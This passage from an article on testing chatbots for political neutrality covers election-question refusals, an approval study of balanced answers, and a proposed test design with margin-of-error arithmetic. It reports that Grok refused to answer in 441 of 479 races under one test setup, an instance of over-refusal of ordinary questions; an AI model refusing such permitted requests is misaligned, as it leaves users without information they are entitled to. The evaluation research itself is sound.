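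Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates by name, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Both conditions changed at once, so it is unclear which one made Grok refuse. Anyone who saw only this version would have reported that Grok usually refuses to answer questions about elections.

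### What a better test would measure

The best evidence that developers can approximate neutrality comes from the approval study, in which GPT 5.4 wrote answers under two sets of instructions. With minimal instructions, liberals' approval was 0.12 higher than conservatives'. With instructions to give both sides, the gap fell to 0.01, as conservatives' approval rose by 0.08 and liberals' fell by only 0.03. Because the model was the same in both cases, a developer could remove a large part of the gap with a few sentences of instructions.

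The results give no single ranking of models, though. OpenAI's models did best on the Swedish writing tasks and worst of the five defaults on equal approval. Gemini did well in several tests, but the tests didn't all use the same version of it.

No score could show that a model is completely neutral. The balanced answers scored 0.68 and 0.69 rather than 1, so many participants had reservations about them. A model could also have no gap on 20 issues and a large gap on the next, or a gap of zero on one measure and a clear slant on another.

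The best test of approximate neutrality would probably build on the approval study, with people on each side of an issue rating answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should use the consumer apps, since those are what voters see, and include long conversations. Bruinsma's team plans to study the effect of a chatbot's history with its user, which their own test left out. The requests should include angry questions and mirrored pairs. Separate reviewers should check the facts, so that a model can't gain approval with false answers that please both sides. An outside organisation should run the test and keep some of the questions secret, to make it harder for developers to train for them.

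It should also report each issue separately, which takes many raters. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and $n$ people on each side rate a model's answers on an issue, the margin of error for the gap is about

$$1.96\times0.3\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

A margin of 0.05 requires about 280 people per side, or roughly 11,000 ratings per model across 20 issues. Assuming an even split between sides, Stray and colleagues had about 93 people per side for each kind of answer on each issue. That gives a margin of nearly 0.09, so their averages over all 20 issues are more reliable than their results for any single issue.

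The organisers would still have to decide what to do about people who belong to neither side. Someone who wants to abolish prisons may dislike both paragraphs of a balanced answer about sentencing, and if the organisers recruit only supporters and opponents of longer sentences, they might count that person as an opponent.
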